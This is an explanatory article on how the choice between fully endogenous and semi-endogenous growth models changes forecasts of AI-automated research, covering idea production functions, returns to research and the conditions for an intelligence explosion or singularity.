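# How the choice between fully endogenous and semi-endogenous growth models shapes forecasts of AI-automated research

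## How growth models describe research, and what copyable researchers change

In economics, idea-based growth theory explains rising output per person by the discovery of new ideas. Its models relate the pace of technological progress to the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge. Economists wrote the standard versions in the 1990s to explain the growth of industrial economies. Forecasters now apply the same equations to research done by AI systems, including research that improves AI systems.

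The two main families of growth models both treat technological progress as the result of research rather than as an assumption, which is why they are called "endogenous". In a *fully endogenous* model, a research workforce of constant size keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. In a *semi-endogenous* model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so lasting growth needs an ever larger research effort. The difference between them is the value of one exponent. That exponent mattered mostly to specialists while all researchers were human, but it matters much more once researchers are software that their owners can copy.

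### Ideas as nonrival goods

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) starts from a difference between ideas and ordinary goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a loaf of bread. An idea is nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same design or computer program at once.

Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If the firm also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive as a result, doubling every input would triple the storage capacity it produces. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is why size matters so much in this literature. Jones (1998) compares the main models in *Growth* and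 finds that in every one of them, a larger economy has either a higher growth rate or a higher level of income per person.

Romer classified human skill as rival. The ability to add is tied to a person, who can only be in one place at a time, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI system that can do research doesn't fit this classification, because its skill is in software. The trained system is nonrival, like a design, but the computing power that runs each copy is still rival.

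### The idea production function

Most of the models share one equation for the output of research:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the number of new ideas per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponents on L and A determine how strongly the rate of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and on the existing stock of ideas.

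λ measures the returns to parallel effort. Suppose that a field goes from 1,000 researchers to 2,000. If λ = 1, new ideas arrive twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they arrive only 41 percent faster (2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41), and the field would need 4,000 researchers to double its output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of the field, attribute values below 1 to duplicated work, or researchers "stepping on toes". A value above 1 would mean that researchers make one another more productive; most models rule it out.

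φ, the spillover exponent, measures how existing ideas affect the search for the next one. Take a team of fixed size that adds 2 ideas a year to a stock of 100, which is growth of 2 percent. What happens when the stock has reached 200?

- If φ = 1, the team now adds 4 ideas a year, and growth is still 2 percent.
- If φ = 0.5, it adds about 2.8, and growth has slipped to 1.4 percent.
- If φ = 0, it adds 2 as before, and growth has halved.
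- If φ = −1, it adds only 1, and growth is down to half a percent.

So a positive φ is not enough to keep growth going. With φ = 0.5, old ideas help the team find more new ones than it used to, but the stock of ideas has grown faster than the number the team finds, so the growth rate falls. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(φ−1), which does not depend on the level of technology only if φ is exactly 1.

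Romer's model has φ = 1, as do the other first-generation fully endogenous models of the early 1990s. He also set λ = 1 and counted human capital (education and training) instead of the number of people. He wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He saw no evidence in recent history that the opportunities for research were running out, and he regarded this as an empirical question that theory could not settle. He also held the supply of human capital constant, so he did not need to consider the effect of a growing research workforce in his model.

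In a semi-endogenous model, φ is below 1, so a given growth rate becomes harder to sustain as technology advances. A constant research workforce produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires the workforce to keep expanding. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technological growth settles at λn/(1−φ). With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, for instance, a workforce growing 1 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent a year. If n falls to zero, technological growth gradually falls toward zero.

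### More researchers, the same growth

The case for φ below 1 came from twentieth-century data. In Romer's equation, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, L, so doubling L permanently doubles the growth rate. Economists call this a scale effect. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tested it against the data in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). He reasoned that if permanent changes in a variable permanently change growth, then a variable that has risen for decades should also have shifted the growth rate, unless another variable happened to offset its effect.

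US growth had stayed nearly constant while research effort climbed steeply. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 fitting a straight line to the logarithm of output per person since 1880 and extending it to 1987, a forecast that misses by only about 5 percent of GDP. The number of US scientists and engineers in research and development, meanwhile, grew more than fivefold from the early 1950s onwards. Jones (2002) found that their share of the US workforce tripled between 1950 and 1993, while growth averaged 1.95 percent a year in 1950–1994, against 1.75 percent in 1870–1929. Growth would have risen far more if it were proportional to research effort.

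In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) therefore kept Romer's framework but let φ fall below 1. On this reading, the extra researchers offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and without them growth would have slowed. Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that growth accelerated along with population over the million years or so before 1900, as one would expect if φ = 1. But Jones notes that this evidence fits a semi-endogenous model equally well, so it does not help to choose between the exponents.

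Alwyn Young proposed a different solution to the same puzzle in *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1995), and the models that followed his are known as second-wave models. They keep the assumption that constant research effort on a product improves that product at a constant rate. But a larger population also develops more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell counts the semi-endogenous and second-wave approaches as the two main ones in the current literature. He also mentions minor alternatives, such as the suggestion that red tape has made researchers less productive.

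### Why the choice hardly mattered for human researchers

After economists ruled out the plain φ = 1 model for a fast-growing research workforce, the remaining models gave similar forecasts for the next few decades, with growth at about the usual rate. Even the plain model's forecast differs little from theirs over a short horizon if the workforce grows slowly. For example, if growth starts at 2 percent and the number of researchers rises by 1 percent a year, technology advances by 49 percent over twenty years in the semi-endogenous model (λ = 1, φ = 0.5) and by 56 percent in the model with φ = 1. A forecaster would have trouble detecting that difference because of recessions and revisions to the statistics.

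The debate among economists was about policy and the very long run. In a fully endogenous model, a permanent subsidy that moves more people into research permanently raises the growth rate. In a semi-endogenous model, the same subsidy raises growth for a while and leaves income higher than it would have been, but the growth rate eventually returns to what population growth allows. These differences are large but take generations to appear.

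The choice between the two models mattered little when all researchers were human, for two reasons. The number of researchers grew slowly, increasing fivefold over four or five decades, which is a doubling about every twenty years. The models also set that number from outside, so better technology (A) did not create more researchers (L).

### When research labour is software

AI changes both features. The 2025 revision of the survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) offers a rough calculation for the pace. If AI software were as capable and as efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia processors in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. The calculation makes a big assumption about AI software, and it depends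 on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain performs. Still, the supply of computing power has grown more than twenty times as fast as the supply of scientists did.

The feedback from A to L is the deeper change. Let C be the computing power devoted to research, and let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, measured as the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power yields. Effective research labour is then

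L = C·A

If a better algorithm halves the computation that each virtual researcher needs, the same chips run twice as many of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this step back to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, around 2000; recent economic models of AI research make it too. Putting C·A in place of L in the idea production function gives

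dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ)

Software efficiency now enters the model twice, as knowledge to build on (through φ) and as additional researchers (through λ). Research output therefore feeds back into research even if the number of chips stays fixed. This feedback is enough to make growth accelerate if φ = 1, but if φ is below 1, growth accelerates only if the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), exceed 1.

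The identity simplifies by leaving out human researchers and assuming that AI systems can already do all the research. It also treats A as a measure of efficiency rather than intelligence, so the model describes a growing number of virtual researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this process an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He thinks the model may be something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also put some of their effort into making their successors smarter.

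A loop of this kind has probably run before, though much more slowly. Kremer modelled the distant past as a process in which population and technology raised each other, and his equations produced accelerating growth. In Jones's account, as Ord tells it, the growth rate was steady. Technology allowed population to grow exponentially, and the larger population drove an exponential rise in technology despite the diminishing returns to ideas. In the AI version, more efficient software adds researchers, as births did, but without the twenty-year wait for a new generation to grow up.

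### Three things that people call an explosion

Writers on AI use "explosion" for at least three outcomes, and switching between them causes much confusion. The easiest way to distinguish them is by how long each successive doubling of A takes.

| Outcome | What the growth rate does | Example: time per doubling | Names in other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | Rises once, then stays put or falls back | 12 months before; 4, 4, 4 … months after | "Permanent increase to the growth rate", where it lasts (Trammell and Korinek) |
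| Explosive growth without a singularity | Keeps rising, but is finite on every date | 12, 6, 4, 3 … months | "Type I growth explosion" (Trammell and Korinek) |
| Finite-time singularity | Rises so fast that A becomes infinite on a definite date | 24, 12, 6, 3 … months | "Type II growth explosion" (Trammell and Korinek); "singular growth" (Ord) |

If automation multiplies the research workforce once and there is no further feedback, growth gets a one-off speed-up. How long it lasts depends on φ, as with the subsidy above. The speed-up can be large without being explosive. The Industrial Revolution took world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year, and Trammell and Korinek class it as a permanent increase in the growth rate rather than an explosion.

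Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising without any increase in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-sustaining acceleration". Trammell and Korinek's Type I is slightly broader because it also includes acceleration driven by population growth, an outside input.

A singularity is the extreme case of explosive growth, in which technology reaches infinity in a finite time. The table shows where the boundary lies. Doublings that take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on never add up to more than 48 months, so infinitely many fit into four years. Doublings that take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 months divided by the number of the doubling) also get shorter without limit, but their sum has no ceiling, so technology grows double-exponentially without ever reaching infinity.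 Ord objects that the usual models leave out this middle possibility. If dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any power above 1 produces a singularity, so explosive growth and a singularity look like the same thing. With other equations, such as one where dA/dt is proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, growth can be explosive without a singularity.

Ord reads a singularity as physicists do, as a sign that the model must fail before the predicted date and that some effect it leaves out must take over. Nobody expects an actual infinity, but the curve may still describe reality well over many orders of magnitude before the model fails.

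The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a still better machine, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the term only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, object that an explosion does not follow if returns diminish or if some other input limits the feedback loop.

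For example, each machine might design a better successor, but with the improvement halving each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on. Every machine would outdo its designer, as Good supposed, but none would ever be as much as 22 percent better than the original. Good described the feedback loop that L = C·A expresses, but his argument leaves out diminishing returns. He made no assumption about λ or φ, which determine whether the gains shrink or grow from one round to the next.

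## Copyable researchers in a fully endogenous model

With φ = 1, the level of technology drops out of the growth rate, which becomes

g = δ L^λ

In a fully endogenous model, the growth rate changes only when the number of researchers changes, so the effect of copying researchers depends on why their number rises. The number could jump once, when AI takes over research. It could keep rising because investors buy more chips. Or the AI researchers could raise it by improving the software they run on.

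### A larger workforce of fixed size

Suppose that automation makes the effective workforce ten times larger and it then stays that size. If λ = 1, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 20 percent, and technology doubles every three and a half years instead of every 35. If λ = 0.5, growth rises to 6.3 percent and a doubling takes 11 years. In both cases, the growth rate rises once and then stays constant for as long as the workforce does, so even a large increase does not produce explosive growth.

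### A workforce that grows with investment in chips

If investors keep adding chips, so that the number of AI researchers grows at a steady rate m, the growth rate of technology itself grows exponentially:

g(t) = g0 e^(λmt)

Here g0 is the growth rate at the start. Dinopoulos and Şener (2007), in *New Directions in Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, describe the same result for ordinary population growth and consider it unrealistic. With human researchers, the acceleration would be slow. If their number rose 1 percent a year and λ = 1, the growth rate would take about 70 years to double. Computing power grows much faster. If the AI workforce doubled every ten months, as the capacity of Nvidia's chips recently has, and λ were 0.5, the growth rate would double every twenty months. Starting at 2 percent a year, it would reach 16 percent after five years and 128 percent after ten.

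Adding up this growth over time gives the level of technology:

A(t) = A0 exp[(g0/λm)(e^(λmt) − 1)]

This is called "double-exponential" growth because it is an exponential inside an exponential. It becomes enormous but remains finite at every date, so there is no singularity. Growth accelerates only while investors keep adding chips. If they stop, it continues at the rate it has reached.

### A workforce that grows with its own discoveries

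Now hold the computing power C fixed and let better software supply the extra researchers, so that L = C·A. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^λ, so it rises with A for any positive λ. To find how fast it rises, let g0 and A0 be the growth rate and the level of technology at the moment of automation, and let x = A/A0.

1. The growth rate is g0 x^λ, so dx/dt = g0 x^(1+λ).
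2. Dividing by x^(1+λ) and integrating from x = 1 gives (1 − x^(−λ))/λ = g0 t.
3. Solving for x gives x = (1 − λ g0 t)^(−1/λ).

The expression in brackets reaches zero, and technology reaches infinity, at

t* = 1/(λ g0)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones solve an equation of the same form, dA/dt = A^(1+φ), and find a singularity at time 1/(φ A0^φ). Their φ corresponds to λ here, and A0^φ is the initial growth rate, so the two formulas agree.

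The date depends heavily on g0. A reasonable figure for technology in the economy as a whole is 2 percent a year. AI software improves much faster. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025) that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which is a continuous growth rate of 69 percent a year.

| Growth rate at automation (g0) | λ | First doubling of A | Singularity (t*) |
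|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1 | 25 years | 50 years |
| 2% a year | 0.5 | 29 years | 100 years |
| 69% a year | 1 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 69% a year | 0.5 | 10 months | 35 months |

These figures assume that the AI workforce starts out doing as much research as the human workforce did. If it is ten times as large at the start and λ = 1, g0 is ten times higher and the singularity arrives in a tenth of the time.

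### What "immediate" means

In a fully endogenous model, the condition for an explosion holds as soon as AI automates research. There is no threshold to cross, so growth begins to accelerate immediately. The explosion itself takes time, though people sometimes describe it as immediate, and g0 and λ determine how long.

If growth starts at 2 percent a year and λ = 1, the acceleration would be hard to notice at first. Growth would be 2.5 percent after ten years, 4 percent after 25, 10 percent after 40, and 100 percent after 49, a year before the singularity. Whatever the value of λ, growth has only doubled halfway to the singularity. If growth instead starts at the pace of AI software progress, with λ = 1, the halfway point comes in less than nine months.

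A small λ delays the explosion but does not prevent it. With λ = 0.1, doubling the workforce raises the output of ideas by only 7 percent. The singularity is then 500 years away if the initial growth rate is 2 percent a year, and about 14 years away if it is 69 percent. The model predicts an explosion for every positive λ, but this prediction is weaker than it sounds, because some other limit would almost certainly intervene over 500 years.

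### Partial automation

The software loop assumes that AI does all the research. With φ = 1, an explosion can also occur if machines do only a small part of it, provided that people can use economic output to build more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls this kind of input "accumulable" and focuses mainly on AI as accumulable labour.

Let A be the level of technology and K the stock of capital, including computers and laboratory equipment, and let the numbers of workers and human researchers stay fixed. Suppose that inputs combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so each input keeps a fixed share of spending however plentiful it becomes. If capital's share of spending is a in goods production and b in research, then output is proportional to A K^a, and dA/dt is proportional to K^b A.

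Savings turn part of output into new capital. Ignoring wear and tear, dK/dt is then proportional to A K^a. It helps to work with k = K^(1−a), because dk/dt is simply proportional to A. In the same terms, dA/dt is proportional to A k^m, where m = b/(1−a). Dividing the second equation by the first shows that A ends up proportional to k^(1+m), and so

dk/dt ∝ k^(1+m)

This equation has the same form as the one for the software loop, with m in place of λ. It leads to a singularity for any b above zero. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a general condition for φ below 1, with a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The amount of automation the condition requires shrinks to zero as φ approaches 1.

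Again, the explosion may be a long way off. If capital does a tenth of the research and a third of the work of making goods, m is 0.15, and an economy whose technology now grows at 2 percent a year is more than three centuries from its singularity.

The result also holds only if no task is an absolute bottleneck. In a Cobb-Douglas research process, enough machines can always make up for a shortage of people. If σ is below 1, they can't, and the pace of research eventually depends on the human researchers. Aghion and colleagues find that in this case, automating some tasks raises long-run growth in the φ = 1 model once, to a new constant rate. With σ = 0.5, for example, automating half the research tasks would raise growth at most fourfold.

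### The growth that did not happen

Jones's evidence against scale effects is also a problem for these forecasts. With φ = 1, the fivefold rise in US researchers should have raised growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent if λ = 1, or to 4.5 percent if λ = 0.5. Anyone who uses φ = 1 to forecast AI research therefore has to explain what offset the extra human effort, and whether it would also offset AI effort.

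A very small λ could reconcile the model with the data. With λ = 0.1, the fivefold rise would have raised growth only from 2 percent to about 2.3 percent, which could easily go unnoticed. But unless AI researchers work in parallel better than people do, the same λ would apply to them and delay the explosion.

Another possibility is that the average quality of researchers fell. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that average ability declined as a larger share of the population went into research. The same decline would not occur with AI, since a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of its best model. If falling quality were the whole explanation, the forecast of an explosion would stand.

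However, falling average ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Average ability would have to fall by 80 percent to cancel a fivefold expansion, which would mean the additional researchers contributed nothing. Ekerdt and Wu's correction is much smaller. It raises r, the returns to research, from a standard estimate of about 1/3 to about 3/5, whereas φ = 1 would require r to be infinite.

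The red-tape explanation comes from the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who suggested in 2019 that changes in culture might also have played a part. Some statistical evidence is consistent with this kind of explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) report that Klüppel and Knott (2023) estimated φ to be between 1.02 and 1.24. Klüppel and Knott found no sign that ideas were running out and suggested that companies had become worse at managing research and outsourced too much of it to universities.

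AI researchers might escape some of these problems. Software doesn't need grant applications or promotion committees, so an AI workforce might avoid the slowdown that comes from managing people, but it would still have to wait for permits and clinical trials. Klüppel and Knott's estimate of the effect of additional researchers, about −0.1, is also a problem for anyone forecasting an explosion. Taken literally, it means that adding researchers slows research.

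Of these explanations, rent-seeking has the most developed model. *Rent Protection as a Barrier to Innovation and Growth* (Dinopoulos and Syropoulos, 2007) models companies that already dominate their markets and spend money to stay there. As Dinopoulos and Şener explain the model, these companies hire lawyers to fight patent cases, keep their methods secret and make their products harder to copy, all of which makes innovation harder for challengers. Growth then depends on the ratio of researchers to lawyers, who stand for all such defensive work. If the population doubles, both numbers double, so growth stays the same.

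The effect of AI depends on which of the two numbers rises faster. If AI multiplies the researchers while the lawyers remain human, the ratio rises and the scale effect returns. If AI does the lawyers' work equally well, the two effects could cancel out, as they did before. The argument is weaker for a single laboratory improving its own software, because there is no established rival to displace.

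Profit can limit research in another way. A company invests in an innovation because it expects to profit from it until a better one comes along. Trammell and Korinek point out that if innovations arrived ever faster, the time a company has to profit from each one would shrink towards zero, and so would its incentive to invest. In models of this kind, growth may not accelerate even if AI makes research capacity abundant.

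### One value on a continuous scale

φ can take any value, and φ = 1 is a single point between two very different outcomes. Take a fixed workforce that starts with growth of 20 percent a year. If φ = 0.9, growth has halved by the time technology has risen a thousandfold. If φ = 1.1, growth has doubled by then, and the model reaches a singularity after 50 years with no additional researchers at all. Economists call φ = 1 a knife-edge assumption, and critics ask why φ should have that value and no other.

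Defenders reply that other theories make similar assumptions. Dinopoulos and Şener give the example of constant returns to scale, the common assumption in economics that doubling every input exactly doubles output. Any model that produces steady exponential growth needs an exact proportionality somewhere. Semi-endogenous models have it in population growth, and Jones argues in *Population and Ideas* that this is the natural place for it, because people reproduce in proportion to their number.

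This reply defends φ = 1 as an explanation for steady past growth but gives no evidence that φ is 1 in AI research. Jones's justification doesn't apply to AI either, since the number of AI researchers depends on chips and software rather than births.

The software loop, by contrast, can still produce a singularity when φ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.5 and software improving at 69 percent a year, lowering φ from 1 to 0.9 delays the singularity from 35 months to 43. The exact value of φ matters most when λ is small, because any positive λ is enough for an explosion at φ = 1, but λ has to be above 0.1 at φ = 0.9.

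## Copyable researchers in a semi-endogenous model

When φ is below 1, the level of technology stays in the equation for the growth rate:

g = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Adding researchers raises growth, but for a given number of researchers, growth is slower the more ideas have already been found. The effect of copying researchers therefore depends on how long their number can keep rising.

### Growth follows the expansion of the workforce

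Growth is steady when the top and the bottom of that fraction rise at the same rate. If the workforce grows at a rate n, the top rises at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom rises at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/(1−φ) = r n

If technology grows faster than this rate, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows down. If it grows more slowly, growth speeds up. Once growth settles, r, the returns to research, is the ratio of technology growth to workforce growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same equation to estimate r, dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort.

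The formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself. If two economies' research workforces both grow 1 percent a year and one workforce is ten times as large, technology grows equally fast in both. The larger economy has a higher level of technology, because on the steady path A is proportional to L^r. With r = 2 its technology is 100 times as advanced, and with r = 0.5 about three times. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) has a fuller model, with saving and investment, in which population growth also drives long-run growth and the share of resources that goes into research mainly sets the level. In that model, the path to steady growth can be uneven. A large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to find that innovation drops sharply and the stock shrinks, after which ideas become easier to find and the economy overshoots in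 the other direction.

AI companies have been expanding their research workforce much faster than any economy does. Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at leading laboratories at about 86 percent a year, as a continuous rate, which means it more than doubles each year. With r = 0.7, hiring at that rate would by itself sustain software growth of 60 percent a year, close to the 69 percent in the earlier examples. A semi-endogenous model therefore attributes some of the recent speed of AI progress to rapid hiring. That part would fade if the hiring stopped and no other source of research labour took over.

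### A single tenfold increase

Suppose that automation makes the workforce ten times larger and it then stays that size. The path of technology follows in three steps.

1. Moving A^φ to the left of the idea production function gives A^(−φ) dA/dt = δ L^λ.
2. The left side is the rate of change of A^(1−φ)/(1−φ).
3. The right side is constant, so A^(1−φ) rises by the same amount every year. Plotted against time, it is a straight line.

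A quantity that rises by a fixed amount each year grows by a smaller and smaller percentage. If g1 is the growth rate just after the copying, growth t years later is

g(t) = g1 / (1 + (1−φ) g1 t)

With λ = 1, a tenfold increase in the research workforce raises growth from 2 percent a year to 20 percent in both models. If the workforce then stays constant, growth remains at 20 percent in the fully endogenous model. In the semi-endogenous model with φ = 0.5, it falls to 10 percent after ten years, 4 percent after 40 and 2 percent after 90, and continues to fall. If the workforce instead keeps growing at 1 percent a year after the jump, growth in the semi-endogenous model eventually returns to 2 percent, with technology 100 times as advanced as it would have been without the jump.

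The gain in technology from the surge depends on φ. At φ = 0.5, technology has quadrupled by the time growth has halved. At φ = −1, growth halves within two and a half years, after technology has improved by only 41 percent. At φ = 0.9, growth takes 50 years to halve, and technology improves about a thousandfold in that time. A semi-endogenous model with φ close to 1 therefore behaves much like a fully endogenous one for longer than most forecasts cover.

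### A workforce that keeps multiplying

Suppose again that the AI workforce doubles every ten months, and that software stays fixed for now, so all the extra researchers come from extra chips. In the φ = 1 model with λ = 0.5, growth rose from 2 percent a year to 16 percent after five years and 128 percent after ten. With φ = 0.5 and everything else the same, growth is 14 percent after five years and 51 percent after ten. It then levels off at 83 percent a year, the growth rate of the workforce, because r = 1 in this example.

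The two models give nearly the same forecasts for the first five years. After twenty years, growth is about a hundred times as fast in the φ = 1 model as in the semi-endogenous model. But even in the semi-endogenous model, technology growth rises from 2 percent a year until technology more than doubles every year, without any feedback from technology to the number of researchers. This growth is fast but not explosive, because it stops accelerating once it has caught up with the supply of chips.

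### When better software adds researchers

With the chips fixed and L = C·A, the growth rate becomes

g = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ−1)

Better software now has two opposite effects on growth. It raises the number of researchers, with an exponent of λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, with an exponent of 1−φ. Growth rises with A only if the first effect is larger:

λ > 1−φ, which is the same as r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

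If r is below 1, each improvement adds researchers, but too few to make up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement. At exactly r = 1, the two effects cancel, and a fixed stock of chips supports steady exponential growth. Setting r = 1 in a closed software loop therefore has the same effect as setting φ = 1 for human researchers. The parallel also holds when investment grows. If r = 1 and the stock of chips grows exponentially, the growth rate of technology also grows exponentially, so technology follows a double exponential.

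Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. The condition r > 1 then means that this population grows fast enough, through its own discoveries alone, to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

The condition does not include the amount of computing power, C, so more chips speed everything up without moving the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same in a model with different equations, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Progress can be fast below the threshold if a lot of resources go into research, and a system above it may at first accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. Rapid benchmark gains are therefore poor evidence of whether a system is above or below the threshold.

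Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition as φ + λ > 1 when research labour can readily substitute for scarce computing power in experiments. They keep human researchers in the model, so total research labour is the humans plus the AI copies. The number of copies is the computing power available to run them, times A, divided by the amount one copy needs. As A rises, the copies outnumber the humans so heavily that the number of humans no longer affects the long-run condition.

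Human researchers do matter at the start. If AI supplies half of all research labour, doubling A increases the workforce by only half. By the same algebra, growth begins to accelerate when AI supplies more than 1/r of research labour, which is 83 percent with r = 1.2 and 50 percent with r = 2. At r = 1.2, a laboratory could therefore pass the long-run test and still see no self-sustaining acceleration while people do a fifth of the work.

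The loop so far contains only software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding condition for several sectors whose discoveries help one another's research.

### Counting doublings

On a steady path, cumulative research (total research effort so far) grows at the same rate as the workforce, and technology grows r times as fast. Technology therefore doubles r times whenever cumulative research doubles, and acceleration requires each doubling of cumulative research to produce more than one doubling of software efficiency.

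An example shows why the dividing line is one doubling of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research. Suppose that λ = 1, r = 1.2, and AI researchers have just raised cumulative research from 1 million researcher-years to 2 million. Software efficiency has doubled 1.2 times, a factor of 2.3, so the same chips now run 2.3 times as many researchers. The next doubling requires 2 million researcher-years, twice as much work as the last, but with 2.3 times the workforce it takes 13 percent less time than the last one did. If r were 0.7, efficiency would have risen only 1.6-fold, and the next doubling would take 23 percent longer than the last.

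The same comparison works for doublings of efficiency itself, which are easier to observe. The exponent on A in the growth rate, λ+φ−1, equals (1−φ)(r−1). Every doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^((1−φ)(r−1)), and the next doubling takes

2^((1−φ)(1−r))

times as long as the last. The table uses φ = 0.5, a first doubling of 12 months, and a fixed stock of chips.

| r | λ | Each doubling takes | First five doublings (months) | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
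|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 11% longer than the last | 12, 13.3, 14.8, 16.4, 18.2 | 30.6 months | 16.7 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | the same time | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 7% less than the last | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7, 9.1 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. In the first row the gains continue forever but come more and more slowly, while the last row ends in a singularity about 15 years after the start. After two doublings, though, the paths are only two months apart. An observer would need to see several more doublings before the difference stood out from the ordinary noise in AI progress.

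The ratio of each doubling time to the last depends on φ as well as r, so two forecasters who agree on r can still disagree about how quickly progress accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through an example with λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research. These values make r about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that after about 17 months AI software would be improving ten times as fast as at the start.

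A λ of 1.40 is above the usual ceiling of 1, and it is hard to see why millions of copies of one system would make one another more productive. If r stays at 1.4 but λ is lowered to 1, growth still explodes, with each doubling taking 82 percent as long as the last, but the tenfold speed-up arrives after 23 months instead of 17.

The starting doubling time is also ambiguous. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same values and calculate that the singularity comes after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If 4.5 months describes only the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the singularity comes after 16.7 months. Their own model replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. This produces a range of dates instead of a single date, but does not change the threshold. An explosion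 is still certain if r stays above 1 and impossible if it doesn't.

Every calculation in this section holds r constant, but Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

### Large accelerations with r below 1

In the model, automating AI research can have a large effect even if r is below 1, because the arrival of copyable researchers can itself be an enormous one-off increase in the workforce.

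Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI research workforce from the number of tokens (fragments of words) that AI systems can generate. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI systems use roughly 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours, which gives 20 million AI researchers. With a tenfold error either way, the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so a thousandfold increase is near the low end of this range.

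This example uses the first row of the table, where r = 0.7, and assumes that software efficiency has been doubling every year. A thousandfold increase in the workforce makes progress about 11 times as fast (1,000 to the power 0.35). Over the next ten months, diminishing returns halve this pace, but software efficiency still rises a hundredfold, which would have taken nearly seven years at the old pace. Progress would take almost nine years to slow to its old rate, if physical limits allowed efficiency to keep rising for that long.

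Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Seven years of advances in ten months fits that description, but they also require the acceleration to be self-sustaining, which it is not when r = 0.7. The first ten months would look much the same to anyone who has to react to the change, whether or not the acceleration was self-sustaining.

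The weak point in this example is the assumption that the research workforce grows a thousandfold overnight, which nobody has observed in any field. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also disputes that each doubling of the workforce would keep speeding up progress by the same percentage. A gradual transition would also spread the surge over a longer period.

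Growth in computing power produces a fast outcome that lasts. If the stock of chips grows at a rate g_C, the AI workforce grows at g_C + g, because both more chips and better software add researchers. Putting that in place of n in the workforce-growth formula gives g = r(g_C + g), and solving for g,

g = r·g_C/(1−r)

This rate is steady, so there is no explosion, but the software loop multiplies the growth that comes from chips. If computing power for research doubles every ten months and r is 1/3, software efficiency doubles every 20 months. With r = 0.5 it doubles every ten months, with r = 0.7 every 4.3 months, and with r = 0.9 about every five weeks. As r approaches 1, the steady rate rises without limit.

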